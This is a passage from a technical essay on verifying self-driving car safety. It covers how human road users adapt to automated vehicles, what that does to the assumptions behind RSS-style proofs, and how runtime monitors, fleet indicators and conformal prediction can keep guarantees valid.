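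The blame theorem still holds when other road users change their behaviour, because it never assumed that they follow the rules. The claim that no collision happens does rely on that assumption, so it is no longer guaranteed. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) calls the blame theorem obvious and sets verification software the harder problem of proving or disproving that every accident has at least one responsible party.

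The theorem may still hold but become less useful in court. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want RSS to match how people interpret the duty of care, and they write that this interpretation follows social norms that "change over time". If short cut-ins in front of automated cars become routine, a court might expect the manufacturer to have planned for them. Such cut-ins would also more clearly count as reasonably foreseeable under IEEE 2846. The entering driver would still be responsible under RSS, but the manufacturer would find it harder to argue that its car could ignore the possibility of a short cut-in.

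### True theorems that cover less driving

Hasuo calls RSS rules irrevocable, because mathematicians have proved them, and expects people to be able to use them for decades. That is right about the theorems. Li and colleagues give a compact way of writing what it leaves out:

$$\hat{G} \wedge A \Rightarrow G$$

Here $\hat{G}$ is the statement proved about the model, $A$ is the assumption that connects the model to the road, and $G$ is the corresponding statement about the real car. No driver can make $\hat{G}$ false, because it concerns only the model. But if $A$ is false, $G$ does not follow, and the car may or may not be safe. The *coverage* of a guarantee is the share of driving in which $A$ holds, and it can shrink even though the theorem remains true.

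Hasuo compares a reckless cut-in to a comet strike, since the ego vehicle would not be responsible for either. The comparison holds for blame but not for coverage, because the car's driving style can affect how often other drivers cut in recklessly, but not how often comets strike.

Coverage as a share of time can be misleading. Suppose a premise fails seven times an hour for 0.6 seconds each time. It then holds for 99.9% of the hour, which sounds excellent, although the proof stops applying every eight or nine minutes. A rate of failures per hour is more informative:

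$$F = \sum_i n_i\, q_i$$

For each type of encounter $i$, $n_i$ is the number per hour and $q_i$ is the share in which a premise fails. A collision that the theorem rules out can happen only if at least one premise fails, so such collisions cannot happen more often than $F$, provided that the sum includes every premise.

Both factors can depend on the driving policy. The Waymo clips in the cut-in study are about nine seconds long and total roughly 65 hours. They contain 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo, or about 11 an hour. The clips come only from faster roads, so this rate doesn't apply to all driving, and some of the events may be tracking noise. But the rate is good enough to show what happens when an engineer takes $q$ from traffic between human drivers and applies it to the Waymo.

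| Assumed smallest gap | Failures per hour expected from human traffic | Failures per hour in front of the Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| 5 m | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The engineer would have underestimated how often the 10-metre assumption fails and overestimated how often the 5-metre one does, because gaps in front of the Waymo are concentrated between 5 and 10 metres. A change in behaviour can therefore make one assumption less reliable and a very similar one more reliable, and the engineer cannot tell which from the shorter median gap alone. A real safety case would use a distance that varies with speed, but the same caution applies.

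### What a failure rate can support

The rate $F$ is only the start of a risk estimate, since most failures do no harm. Putze and colleagues examine ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a driving system works as designed but its design or abilities are inadequate. The standard's risk model includes how often the conditions that trigger a hazard occur, whether the people involved can still avoid harm, and how severe the harm would be. Putze and colleagues would also include the automated system's own ability to avoid harm, which makes sense here because the ego vehicle can often brake harder than its proof requires.

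These later factors have to account for most of the reduction in risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for no more than one death in a billion hours of driving. If a premise fails 7.3 times an hour, meeting that target requires that fewer than one failure in seven billion end in a death. The theorem cannot show this, because it does not apply once the premise has failed. The evidence has to come from evasive manoeuvres, the low speed of most impacts and how seldom people cut in and then brake hard.

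*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) shows how ISO 21448 sets a target for a comparable rate. The example is an automatic emergency brake that sometimes brakes for no reason, risking a collision from behind. The standard compares these false alarms with the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Dividing the distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of such collisions gives the average distance the system must cover between false alarms, before any safety factor. This is cautious, because many false alarms cause no collision. But the number that do depends on how closely people follow, so the same brake becomes more dangerous if drivers start following automated cars more closely.

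The standard's example checks a target on the road using the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently and at a constant average rate. Betschinske and colleagues state both assumptions, and behavioural adaptation could break either. If the failure rate rose steadily to double its initial value over a year of recording, the average for the year would be 25% below the rate on the last day. A driver who takes a Waymo's turn at the same stop sign every morning would also contribute many failures that come from one habit. An engineer would learn much less about a city from twenty failures by that driver than from twenty by different people. ISO 21448 also requires companies to monitor after release whether their estimate of the remaining risk was accurate, which would help to reveal a rising rate.

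### Does the simulator argument apply to fitted limits?

The RSS paper gives the strongest argument for distrusting old data. Suppose a simulator predicts the probability of an accident under a driving policy $\pi$ to within one in a billion. The company then switches to a new policy $\pi'$, which has a one in 100 million probability of doing something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to an accident. The simulator may not model this reaction, but its predictions for $\pi$ were still accurate because $\pi$ never took the odd action. Its error for $\pi'$ could be ten times the permitted amount. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy itself.

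The same reasoning works for a limit $L$ that an engineer has fitted to recorded behaviour $b$, such as how hard drivers brake. The recordings support the statement

$$P_\pi(b > L) \le \epsilon$$

where $\pi$ is the policy of the car that made them and $\epsilon$ is the accepted chance of exceeding the limit. The safety case needs the same statement for $\pi'$, but the recordings contain no encounters with $\pi'$. Nothing in them rules out that people will exceed the limit more often around the new policy. An engineer who applies the Dutch or Shanghai figures to an automated car has already changed the policy once.

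The argument is weaker in one respect for limits than for simulators, because a limit doesn't have to reproduce traffic accurately and only has to be loose enough that drivers stay within it. If drivers leave more room now that Waymo's cars are more assertive, a minimum gap fitted to the older recordings is still valid and only makes the car a little too cautious.

It also shows only that a limit may fail, not that it probably will. Refitting every limit whenever the planning software changes would be excessive. For example, a change in how the car parks gives nobody a reason to brake harder in front of it on a motorway. New data are most urgent when the change affects something other people can notice and respond to, such as how long the car waits at a crosswalk or how much space it leaves ahead.

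RSS avoids part of the problem by leaving regulators to set its numbers. A regulator can decide how hard a driver may brake, and the blame theorem treats that limit as a rule regardless of how people drive. The claim that the ego vehicle will not hit the car ahead also requires real drivers to stay within the limit. Apart from physics, the only evidence that they will is data on their behaviour, so the RSS paper's objection to simulators also applies to its own braking limit.

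### The defence of wide physical limits

An engineer could assume limits so wide that no road user can exceed them. The proof would then hold however people adapted, and the engineer would not need to find out why they did.

For braking, assuming the worst case is a good defence, and it increases the required gap moderately. In the cut-in example, the gap rises from 8.6 to 12.9 metres if the entering car is assumed able to brake at 12 m/s², and to 21.5 metres if it can stop instantly. Koopman and colleagues warn against choosing a "worst" case that is only probably the worst, which they write "simply buries the problem".

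The defence does not work for cut-ins, because a wide braking limit does not stop a car from merging too close. If the ego vehicle relied only on physical limits, it would have to allow for any neighbour moving over at any moment. In the simplest set-based model, a car can accelerate at 8 m/s² in any direction, so it can move three metres sideways in less than nine-tenths of a second. The ego vehicle could then hardly ever drive beside another car. To be useful, it has to assume that neighbours stay in their lanes or leave room when they merge, even though people can choose not to.

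Wide braking limits may make that premise less likely to hold, because a longer following gap leaves more space to cut into. In Koopman and colleagues' example, removing the limit on the front car's braking raised the gap on a good road from 40 to 72 metres. In busy traffic, other vehicles will probably merge into a 72-metre gap, and the following car has to drop back after each one to restore it. An engineer who widens the braking limit therefore has to account for the extra cut-ins as well as the hard braking that the new limit covers.

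## Modelling why people react to the car

Physical limits cannot replace assumptions about merging or giving way, so an engineer who changes the driving policy needs to predict how people will respond. One approach is to use a *policy-invariant model*, which describes what people want and how they form beliefs about the ego vehicle, and assumes that neither changes with the driving policy. The engineer then derives people's behaviour separately for each policy.

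The driver waiting at a side road can serve as an example. In the noisily rational model with $\beta = 1$, the chance of "go" rose from 0.12 to 0.73 once drivers knew that the ego vehicle always stops. Suppose that going immediately saves time worth 1, that a crash would cost 30, and that the driver believes the ego vehicle will fail to stop with probability $q$. Then

$$Q(\text{go}) = 1 - 30q$$

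A driver who puts $q$ at 10% gives "go" the original value of −2. Once the driver learns that the ego vehicle always stops, $q$ falls to zero and the value rises to +1. The driver's aims, represented by the 1 and the 30, do not change.

The engineer can also predict how drivers would respond to an untried policy. If drivers came to believe that the ego vehicle would fail to stop 5% of the time, "go" would have a value of −0.5 and a probability of 0.38. The engineer could not have worked out that probability from the measured frequency of 12% alone. But the prediction is only correct if the value of 30 is, and it applies only after drivers have learned how the car behaves.

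### The source in economics

The economist Robert Lucas gave the best-known statement of this idea in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments compared policies using models fitted to past data. Lucas objected that people's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the relationships in the model. A model could forecast the next few months well and still be useless for comparing policies. By his rough calculation, an investment tax credit that firms knew to be temporary could have about seven times the effect of a permanent one.

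Lucas also thought that outsiders can predict how people will respond to a new rule only when those people understand it. People discover an unannounced policy change gradually, and their behaviour in the meantime is hard to forecast. Marc Schreiber, the San Francisco pedestrian who expected a Waymo to wait longer than it did, was in that position.

### Pedestrians who know that the car will stop

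*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to model encounters between pedestrians and automated cars as a game of chicken. In that game, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but both do far worse if neither swerves. A pedestrian who steps in front of a human driver has to allow for the chance that the driver is drunk or distracted. An automated car that always yields removes this risk, so pedestrians can take priority whenever they like. Millard-Ball compares the passenger's experience to driving down a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children", in a passage quoted by UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*.

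Millard-Ball's own summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), adds the condition that the car must have enough distance to brake. If pedestrians judged that distance perfectly, they would step out more often but only where the car could stop, so the car would lose time without becoming less safe. But they have to learn the distance from experience. Suppose they have often seen cars travelling at 14 m/s stop for someone who steps out 25 metres ahead. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² can just stop in that distance. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², it reaches the pedestrian's path after about two seconds, still travelling at 7 m/s (26 km/h). By then, someone walking at normal speed is about three metres into the road.

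Some evidence from real streets suggests that people exploit cautious vehicles. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) describes trials of an automated minibus in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Once local people had learned that the minibus stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of it, and some pedestrians did so for fun. The paper gives no counts, so we can't tell from it how often this happened.

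Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, analyse a similar case with a cyclist at a zebra crossing. The cyclist can yield, dismount and walk, or ride across, while the vehicle can go or stop. An automated vehicle always does best by stopping, so the cyclist rides across. This result assumes the cyclist can recognise an automated vehicle.

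Against a human driver, the same game has three *equilibria*, meaning combinations of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own:

- The cyclist yields and the driver goes.
- The cyclist rides and the driver stops.
- Both choose at random, with the cyclist riding about 6% of the time and the driver going about 3% of the time.

Michieli and Badia chose the payoffs by hand, so the percentages are only illustrative. They also tried a version in which the vehicle has priority and anyone who crosses in front of it pays a fine. In that version, the only equilibrium was for the cyclist to yield and the automated vehicle to go. The prediction that people will take over the road therefore depends on traffic law and its enforcement as well as on the car.

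### Sequential Chicken

In these models each side makes a single decision about whether to give way, but people approaching a crossing keep adjusting their speed. Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, represent this as a series of small games, which they call *Sequential Chicken*. It has the following parts:

- **State:** the number of squares between each player and the point where their paths cross, written $(y, x)$.
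- **Moves:** in each turn, both players choose at the same time whether to advance one square (slow) or two (fast). They cannot stop, swerve or signal.
- **Payoffs:** each player loses time by arriving late, and both pay a crash cost $C$ if they are within one square of the crossing point together. A recent version measures $C$ in seconds, as the delay a person would accept to avoid a crash.

The value of a state is what each player can expect from there if both play as well as possible. It depends on the four states that could come next:

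$$V(y,x) = \operatorname{val}\big[\,V(y-a,\;x-b)\,\big]_{a,b\,\in\,\{1,2\}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of squares the two players advance, and "val" is the equilibrium value of the two-by-two game that their choices form. Since every move brings the players closer to the crossing point, the calculation can start there and work outwards.

Suppose that a turn lasts one second and both players are two squares away. If only one slows down, the other passes first and the slower player loses half a second. If both slow down, they still crash, because both end up one square from the crossing point. Let $s$ be the chance that the other player slows. Slowing then costs $\tfrac{1}{2} + sC$ on average, and going fast costs $(1-s)C$. A player is willing to choose at random only if these costs are equal, which gives

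$$s = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4C}$$

This determines the value of being two squares away, which is needed to solve the games at three squares, four squares, and so on. The table gives each player's chance of slowing when both are the same distance away.

| Squares from the crossing point | Crash cost of 3 s | Crash cost of 100 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 51% |
| 6 | 29% | 60% |
| 2 | 42% | 50% |

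Players with a high crash penalty slow down earlier. Starting from ten squares away, two players crash about 8% of the time if the penalty is 3 seconds and about 1% of the time if it is 100 seconds.

Fox and colleagues show that the chance of a collision can never be zero when players reveal their intentions only through their positions. If one player were certain to yield, the other would never have to. This is a serious problem for a verified car, because a fail-safe trajectory or a proper response is meant to stop the car before it hits anyone. A pedestrian who knows this has no reason to believe that the car will hit them if they don't yield.

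Camara and colleagues suggest replacing the threat of a collision with milder penalties, such as sounding the horn or spraying people with water. Later work suggests that coming uncomfortably close to people may be a sufficient penalty. A car could do any of these while keeping enough room to stop, so these penalties could in principle be compatible with a proof that it hits nobody.

### An experiment with a real vehicle

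In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested the game with people on foot. (This is Rakshit Soni, not the Soni who led the Dutch experiment with the fake self-driving Prius.) Twenty-seven participants each made 20 crossings in front of a small automated vehicle with a passenger aboard. The vehicle was limited to 0.2 m/s for safety, and participants had to step on every floor tile, which slowed them to a similar speed.

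Whenever the vehicle and a pedestrian were on course to meet, the vehicle's software played Sequential Chicken with a crash penalty of 100 seconds. The researchers had to hide pedestrians from the vehicle's normal obstacle avoidance, so safety depended on the passenger, who could cut the power by releasing a switch. The participants knew this, and they knew that the vehicle would sometimes try to go first and that an emergency stop would count as a failed crossing.

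The recordings contain 572 conflict states, moments when the pedestrian and the vehicle would have met if neither changed speed. Pedestrians eventually went first in 57% of them. Between 4 metres and 1 metre from the crossing point, their chance of yielding rose much as the model predicts. Within 1 metre, almost all of them yielded, although the model predicts that only about half would.

The model fitted best with a crash cost of 3 seconds. Soni and Fox would expect people in real traffic to treat a collision as being as bad as losing something like millions of seconds. They suggest that participants did not fear a vehicle this slow and trusted the passenger to intervene. The model's "crash" also includes coming close without touching, which may be unpleasant but does no harm. Similarly, when Camara and colleagues had 16 people play Sequential Chicken as a board game in 2018, the players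 seemed to care more about saving time than about avoiding crashes.

The passenger made three emergency stops in 540 crossings. All three participants involved said they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that protection. Three cases are few, and people do not always know why they did something, but the explanation is plausible. It suggests that a safety mechanism can make people bolder once they know about it.

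### Is the crash cost stable?

A fitted crash cost combines several things. It can be written as

$$C = hK + D$$

where $K$ is the cost of an injury, $h$ is the pedestrian's estimate of the chance that a conflict ends in one, and $D$ is the discomfort of a near miss. If $K$ is a million seconds, $h$ is one in a million and $D$ is 2 seconds, then $C$ is 3 seconds. If $h$ is one in ten, as it might be on a fast road, $C$ is about 100,000 seconds for the same person with the same aims.

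$K$ and $D$ might therefore be policy-invariant even though $C$ is not. An engineer should not apply the 3-second figure to a street, or assume it will stay the same after a company improves its emergency braking. Soni and Fox propose that future models penalise close approaches and real collisions separately. Such models would also need a separate measure of how likely people think a collision is.

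It is also unclear whose crash cost the experiment measured. In the calculation at two squares, $s$ is the chance of slowing that makes the *other* player indifferent, so it depends on the other player's crash cost. This makes no difference if both players have the same cost, as Soni and Fox assume, but the vehicle was using a crash cost of 100 seconds. If the costs differ and people play the equilibrium, the pedestrians' yielding shows what crash cost they attribute to the vehicle. Soni and Fox mention a related result that when a strong player such as a car meets a weaker pedestrian, the car yields less often at equilibrium, while the pedestrian's chance of yielding does not change.

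If the 3 seconds represents that, it is a belief about the car that a new driving policy could easily change. The participants may also have been learning how the vehicle behaved. Soni and Fox fitted one value to all the crossings together, but comparing each person's first and last few crossings would show whether the value changed.

### Measuring responses without assuming motives

Engineers can measure how people respond to each kind of car rather than guess at people's aims. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 50 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. At an intersection with yield signs, each driver encountered automated cars that always yielded, cars that never yielded, and cars that made decisions by imitating human drivers.

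A *response map* predicts the driver's acceleration or braking from the recent movements of both cars:

$$u_h = w_h^{\top}\mathbf{x}_h + w_{av}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_{av} + b$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_h$ and $\mathbf{x}_{av}$ contain the positions of the human-driven and automated cars over three seconds, ending half a second earlier to allow for reaction time. The weights $w_h$ and $w_{av}$ and the constant $b$ come from the data. The map does not require people to choose what is best for them.

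The maps differed by type of car. In one left-turn scenario, drivers braked when a yielding or imitating car was close, but accelerated when it was a car that never yielded, because that car would soon be out of the way. Broaddus and colleagues conclude that a company can influence how people drive by changing how its cars drive.

That conclusion is reasonable, but different maps do not prove that drivers followed different rules. A driver with a single rule, to brake for a car that is staying in the way and accelerate when it is leaving, would also produce different maps for slow and fast cars. Some maps are also based on little data. The one for the yielding car in this scenario comes from about eight trials, and each map has roughly 240 weights. A response map is useful for describing behaviour around a particular policy, but engineers would need new data for a new policy.

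### Preferences recovered from recordings

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a *reward function* from what people do. The function scores how much they like each situation. If drivers had the same reward function when following automated cars as when following human-driven ones, it would be a good candidate for a policy-invariant model.

Wen and colleagues applied this method to Waymo's public data and found that the rewards differed. They used 264 stretches of driving in which a person followed a Waymo and 1,376 in which a person followed another person, and sorted most of the followers into aggressive and non-aggressive drivers. They also fitted a standard car-following model to each stretch, and in both groups the fitted maximum acceleration and preferred headway differed significantly depending on whether the car ahead was automated.

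The sorting makes this result harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues classed 56% of the sorted drivers behind a Waymo as aggressive, but only 29% of those behind a person. Within each class, the average headway was slightly longer behind the Waymo. For aggressive drivers, it was 2.24 seconds behind a Waymo and 1.98 seconds behind a person. If Waymos make some ordinary drivers follow more closely, those drivers may count as aggressive behind a Waymo but non-aggressive behind a person, so each class may contain different kinds of drivers in the two cases.

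The reward can also differ when drivers want the same things. The reward function uses only speed, distance, relative speed and acceleration, with no term for how suddenly the driver expects the car ahead to brake. If people expect a Waymo to brake smoothly, they may accept a different gap for the same level of risk, and this will appear in the reward as a change in preferences. The result is good evidence that this reward function is not policy-invariant, but one that included expectations might be.

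Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, inferred drivers' preferences from 7,636 lane changes in Waymo's data. They used a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each driver is noisily rational and expects the other to be as well. Individual and shared interests conflicted in only about 4% of cases for the driver changing lanes and 11% for the driver behind. Very few of these conflicts had the payoffs of Chicken. More often, a driver did better by cooperating only if the other driver also cooperated, or did better by acting selfishly whatever the other driver did.

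In simulations based on these payoffs, drivers became more cooperative over repeated encounters whatever the share of automated cars, a more hopeful prediction than Millard-Ball's. Chung and colleagues present the study mainly as a demonstration of a method, because the recordings contain inaccuracies. The study also concerns lane changes, not crossings. But it gives engineers a reason to check that an encounter is a game of Chicken before using a model that assumes it is.

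### What a verifier could use

A proof could include a bound on preferences, for example that a crash would lower every driver's utility by at least 30. In the side-road example, this limits the probability of "go" to 0.38 if drivers believe that the ego vehicle fails to stop 5% of the time. But if they believe that it always stops, they go with probability 0.73 however bad they think a crash would be, because they don't expect one. The bound therefore doesn't limit how often people go in front of the cars they have most reason to exploit, or how often they go when they wrongly believe that the car will stop.

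Alternatively, the proof could cover every action that occurs in any equilibrium, without assuming which equilibrium people will follow, but this would rule out few actions. In Michieli and Badia's game with a human driver, the cyclist yields in one equilibrium and rides in another, so the vehicle would have to allow for both. In the mixed equilibrium of Sequential Chicken, two evenly placed players may each go fast or slow at every turn until one of them yields. People who are still learning how a car behaves may not be following any equilibrium.

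A response map that gives a range of actions for each situation would fit more easily into a reachability calculation, where it could replace the fixed set of actions $U_o$ with one that depends on what both cars are doing. Broaddus and colleagues say that their maps could take this form and would suit safety analysis, but they have not yet done it. The range would also need testing on new drivers, because Driggs-Campbell's empirical reachable sets contained far fewer new paths than intended.

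None of these is yet a sound premise for a proof, but a model of motives can help engineers decide which premises to use. Suppose a safety case assumes that waiting drivers will yield, and the ego vehicle meets ten of them an hour. The two-action model predicts that the assumption will fail 1.2 times an hour if drivers are wary of the car, and 7.3 times an hour once they know it always stops. An engineer who sees this before release can keep "go" in the predicted set and accept that the car will slow down more often. The proof then covers drivers who go, even if the model's estimate of their motives is wrong.

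## Keeping a guarantee valid after people or the car's driving change

A model of people's motives can help engineers guess which of the proof's assumptions will fail, but after the car is released they also need to check whether those assumptions hold. The car's sensors already track other road users, so its software can compare their behavior with the assumptions and log every breach.

### Checking the premises while driving

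*Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) describes an early attempt with a simulated service robot. The researchers verified passive safety under assumptions about the surroundings, then added a monitor that checked those assumptions as the robot moved. With the monitor, the robot stayed safe in a wider range of surroundings than the assumptions covered.

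An engineer who writes such a monitor by hand may forget a premise. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses a theorem prover to derive the monitor from the verified model. At each check, the monitor tests whether any run of the model could lead from the previous measurements to the latest ones. If so, the safety proof covers what just happened; otherwise, the car starts a fail-safe action.

Strauss and Mitsch derived a monitor of this kind for the RSS following distance. It has two cases:

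- If the gap is safe, both cars must keep within the limits on acceleration and braking.
- If the gap is unsafe, the ego vehicle must brake at $b_{min}$ or harder, or have stopped, and the front car must brake no harder than $b_{max}$.

In one simulation, a faulty controller accelerated for one time step too long. The monitor raised the alarm at that moment, early enough for braking to prevent a crash. The printed formula seems to be missing a minus sign before the front car's braking limit, so engineers should derive the formula themselves rather than copy it.

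This formula checks the cars' accelerations but not their movements. In the earlier cut-in example, a car enters 7.5 metres ahead when the required gap is 8.6 metres. If the ego vehicle brakes as required and the other driver does not brake too hard, the formula is satisfied, even though the proof does not cover a gap that was too short from the start. To detect the cut-in, the monitor also has to check positions, as the full ModelPlex method does. The cut-in would then fail the check, because the model does not allow the front car to go from 40 metres ahead to 7.5 metres in a tenth of a second.

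The alarm comes only after the assumption has failed. Mitsch and Platzer say that the fail-safe action is provably safe only if reality departs from the model by a limited amount. In the running example, the ego vehicle can still stop in time if the driver in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. If the front car hits a boulder and stops instantly, the ego vehicle needs about 38 metres to stop, even braking at 8 m/s², but has only 22.

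Sensor errors also produce false breaches and hide real ones. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) points out that the software can judge whether reality fits the model only from measurements. If two speed readings taken a tenth of a second apart are each off by 0.1 m/s, the calculated braking can be wrong by 2 m/s². A driver who brakes at 7 m/s² might then appear to have broken a limit of 8 m/s². The log should therefore keep the raw measurements so that someone can recheck the event.

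### Deciding in advance what a breach will trigger

When a road user breaks a traffic rule, the set-based software from Munich stops applying the assumption that they will obey it, but only for that road user. A log from a whole fleet can show that the initial assumption is wrong for everyone.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to use such data to keep checking the *safety case*, the structured argument that their product is safe enough. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) analyses the *safety performance indicators* that the standard uses for this. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false. The claim can also be false when the quantity stays within the threshold, so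 staying within it is weaker evidence for the claim than crossing it is against the claim.

UL 4600 does not let companies rely only on lagging indicators, which measure harm that has already occurred, such as crashes. Leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, give a warning beforehand. Violations of a proof's assumptions make good leading indicators because they are far more common than crashes.

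*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what developers should specify for each condition they monitor. An entry for cut-ins might look like this, with invented numbers:

| To specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | At most 21% of merging vehicles leave less than the RSS distance |
| Signal and update rate | Gap and speeds as a vehicle enters the lane; fleet total updated daily |
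| Threshold | A statistical test shows that the share exceeds 23% |
| Response and deadline | Lower top speed in dense traffic within 24 hours |
| Authority | The head of safety, who alone can lift the restriction |

Slowing down makes the assumption easier to meet. If both cars in the running example travel at 15 m/s instead of 20, the required gap falls from 22 metres to 15, so more of the gaps people leave are long enough. If slowing down is not enough, Ratiu and colleagues suggest keeping the cars out of certain areas and, in the extreme case, taking the whole fleet off the road. When front drivers brake harder than expected, the company can instead raise the assumed braking limit, but this requires longer gaps, which lead to more cut-ins.

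The company should settle these responses before release because the fleet will keep driving while people debate what to do. A thousand cars that each drive ten hours a day spend 70,000 hours on the road in a week. Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that a response may still come too late, and that nobody can show in advance that a set of indicators is complete. To check the indicators, they propose counting the losses that occurred without an earlier warning from a lower-level indicator. They analysed the argument for using indicators but have not tested it on a fleet.

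### Telling a trend from chance

Some weeks will have more breaches than others even if nobody's behaviour has changed. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied separately each week, has a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a test that a company can check as often as it likes. The test uses recordings from before release to calculate an upper bound on the normal breach rate, then adds a tolerance for changes too small to matter. After each new encounter, it calculates a lower bound on the average breach rate since release, and raises an alarm if this exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The chance that it *ever* raises a false alarm stays below a chosen figure, such as 5%.

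Suppose 10% of 1,000 merging vehicles left too little room before release. If half of the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm is assigned to the upper bound on this rate, a standard formula gives a bound of 14.3%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the alarm sounds only when the lower bound on the rate after release exceeds 16.3%, so a rise in the true rate from 10% to 16% might never trigger it. With 10,000 merging vehicles, the threshold falls to 13.4%. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter bounds, which help when breaches are rare, but a company with few recordings from before release will still miss moderate changes.

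The test is also slow to detect a late change because it averages over the whole time since release. If the rate stays at 10% for a year and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another six months to pass 13.4%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every point in time and raising an alarm when any of these tests does. A false alarm will then come eventually, so developers have to consider the average time between false alarms.

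The test assumes independent encounters, as the Poisson check in ISO 21448 does. Somebody also has to decide whether each apparent breach was real, which may mean watching a video. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce this work by having software label most events and correcting its estimate with a small hand-checked sample. Suppose the software finds breaches in 12% of unchecked encounters and 13% of the sample, but people confirm breaches in only 9% of the sample. The software overcounts by 4 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 12 − 4 = 8%. The correction removes the bias however poor the software is, although poor software makes the estimate less precise. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image recognition, language models and telecommunications, so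 its value for traffic data can so far only be inferred.

### Conformal prediction, and how a new policy breaks it

Monitoring shows when an assumption has failed under the current driving policy. But a company planning a new policy needs a guarantee that holds from the policy's first day, before it has recorded how people respond. The most developed attempt to provide one builds on *conformal prediction*, which Lindemann and colleagues used to turn the errors of past predictions into a circle around the next person's predicted position.

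The guarantee depends on a symmetry between the recorded pedestrians and the new one. Suppose an engineer has recorded the largest prediction error for each of 19 pedestrians, and a twentieth arrives. If nothing sets this person apart from the others, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest error. A circle around the predicted position, with a radius equal to the largest of the 19 recorded errors, therefore has at least a 95% chance of containing the newcomer.

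In general, the radius is the error at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ among $N$ sorted errors, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of failure. The symmetry, called *exchangeability*, means that every order of the old and new errors is equally likely.

A new driving policy can break exchangeability. If the 19 pedestrians crossed in front of a slow car and the twentieth faces one that accelerates, there is no reason to think the twentieth is as likely as each of the others to have the largest error. New recordings alone do not help, because the new radius computed from them changes the policy again.

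### Adding a margin for the next policy

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues deal with this circle by going round it in small steps, with a safety margin at each:

1. Start with a radius so large that it is valid for the first policy. In practice, this means one that would do for any permitted policy.
2. Plan a drive that keeps clear of the circle, carry it out many times and record how people move.
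3. Calculate the radius $q$ that these recordings call for.
4. Add a margin for the planned change of policy.
5. Plan again with the new radius and return to step 2.

The radius for the next round is

$$r_{\text{new}} = q + \beta\,\lVert \pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}} \rVert$$

The last factor is the largest change in the car's controls at any moment of the plan. The *sensitivity* $\beta$ is the most a person's path can shift per unit of that change. If the measured radius is 1.2 metres, the new plan changes the car's speed by up to 0.6 m/s, and a person's path shifts by at most 0.5 metres for each 1 m/s, then the margin is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 metres and the new radius is 1.5 metres.

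The new plan depends on the new radius, so the software has to find both together. It can search for the smallest radius that satisfies the equation. There is also a direct formula if the engineer knows how strongly the planner reacts to the radius. Multiplying that figure by $\beta$ gives $\kappa$, a bound on how many metres people's paths shift for each metre of change in the radius. When the recordings call for a smaller radius than the old one, the formula is

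$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{q + \kappa\, r_{\text{old}}}{1+\kappa}$$

With an old radius of 2 metres, a measured radius of 1.2 metres and $\kappa = 0.3$, the new radius is about 1.38 metres. It stays above the measured radius to allow for what people may do once the car drives less cautiously.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that each round is safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$, as long as the planner can find a path clear of the circle. This holds even if the radius never settles. Their proof that the radius settles requires $\kappa$ to be below one third. At $\kappa = 0.2$, for example, the distance from the final radius at least halves in each round, apart from errors due to limited data.

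### How many recordings each policy needs

Any set of recordings may happen to contain unusually predictable people, which makes the radius too small. The method therefore has a second number, $\delta$, the accepted chance that the recordings are misleading in this way. To allow for it, the engineer calculates the radius for a stricter failure level than the one promised:

$$\bar\alpha = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

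Here $n$ is the number of runs. The result must be above zero, so $n$ has to exceed $\ln(1/\delta)/2\alpha^2$. With $\delta$ = 0.01, the requirements are:

| Accepted chance of failure, $\alpha$ | Runs needed for each policy |
|---|---|
| 5% | more than 921 |
| 1% | more than 23,025 |
| One in a million | about 2.3 trillion |

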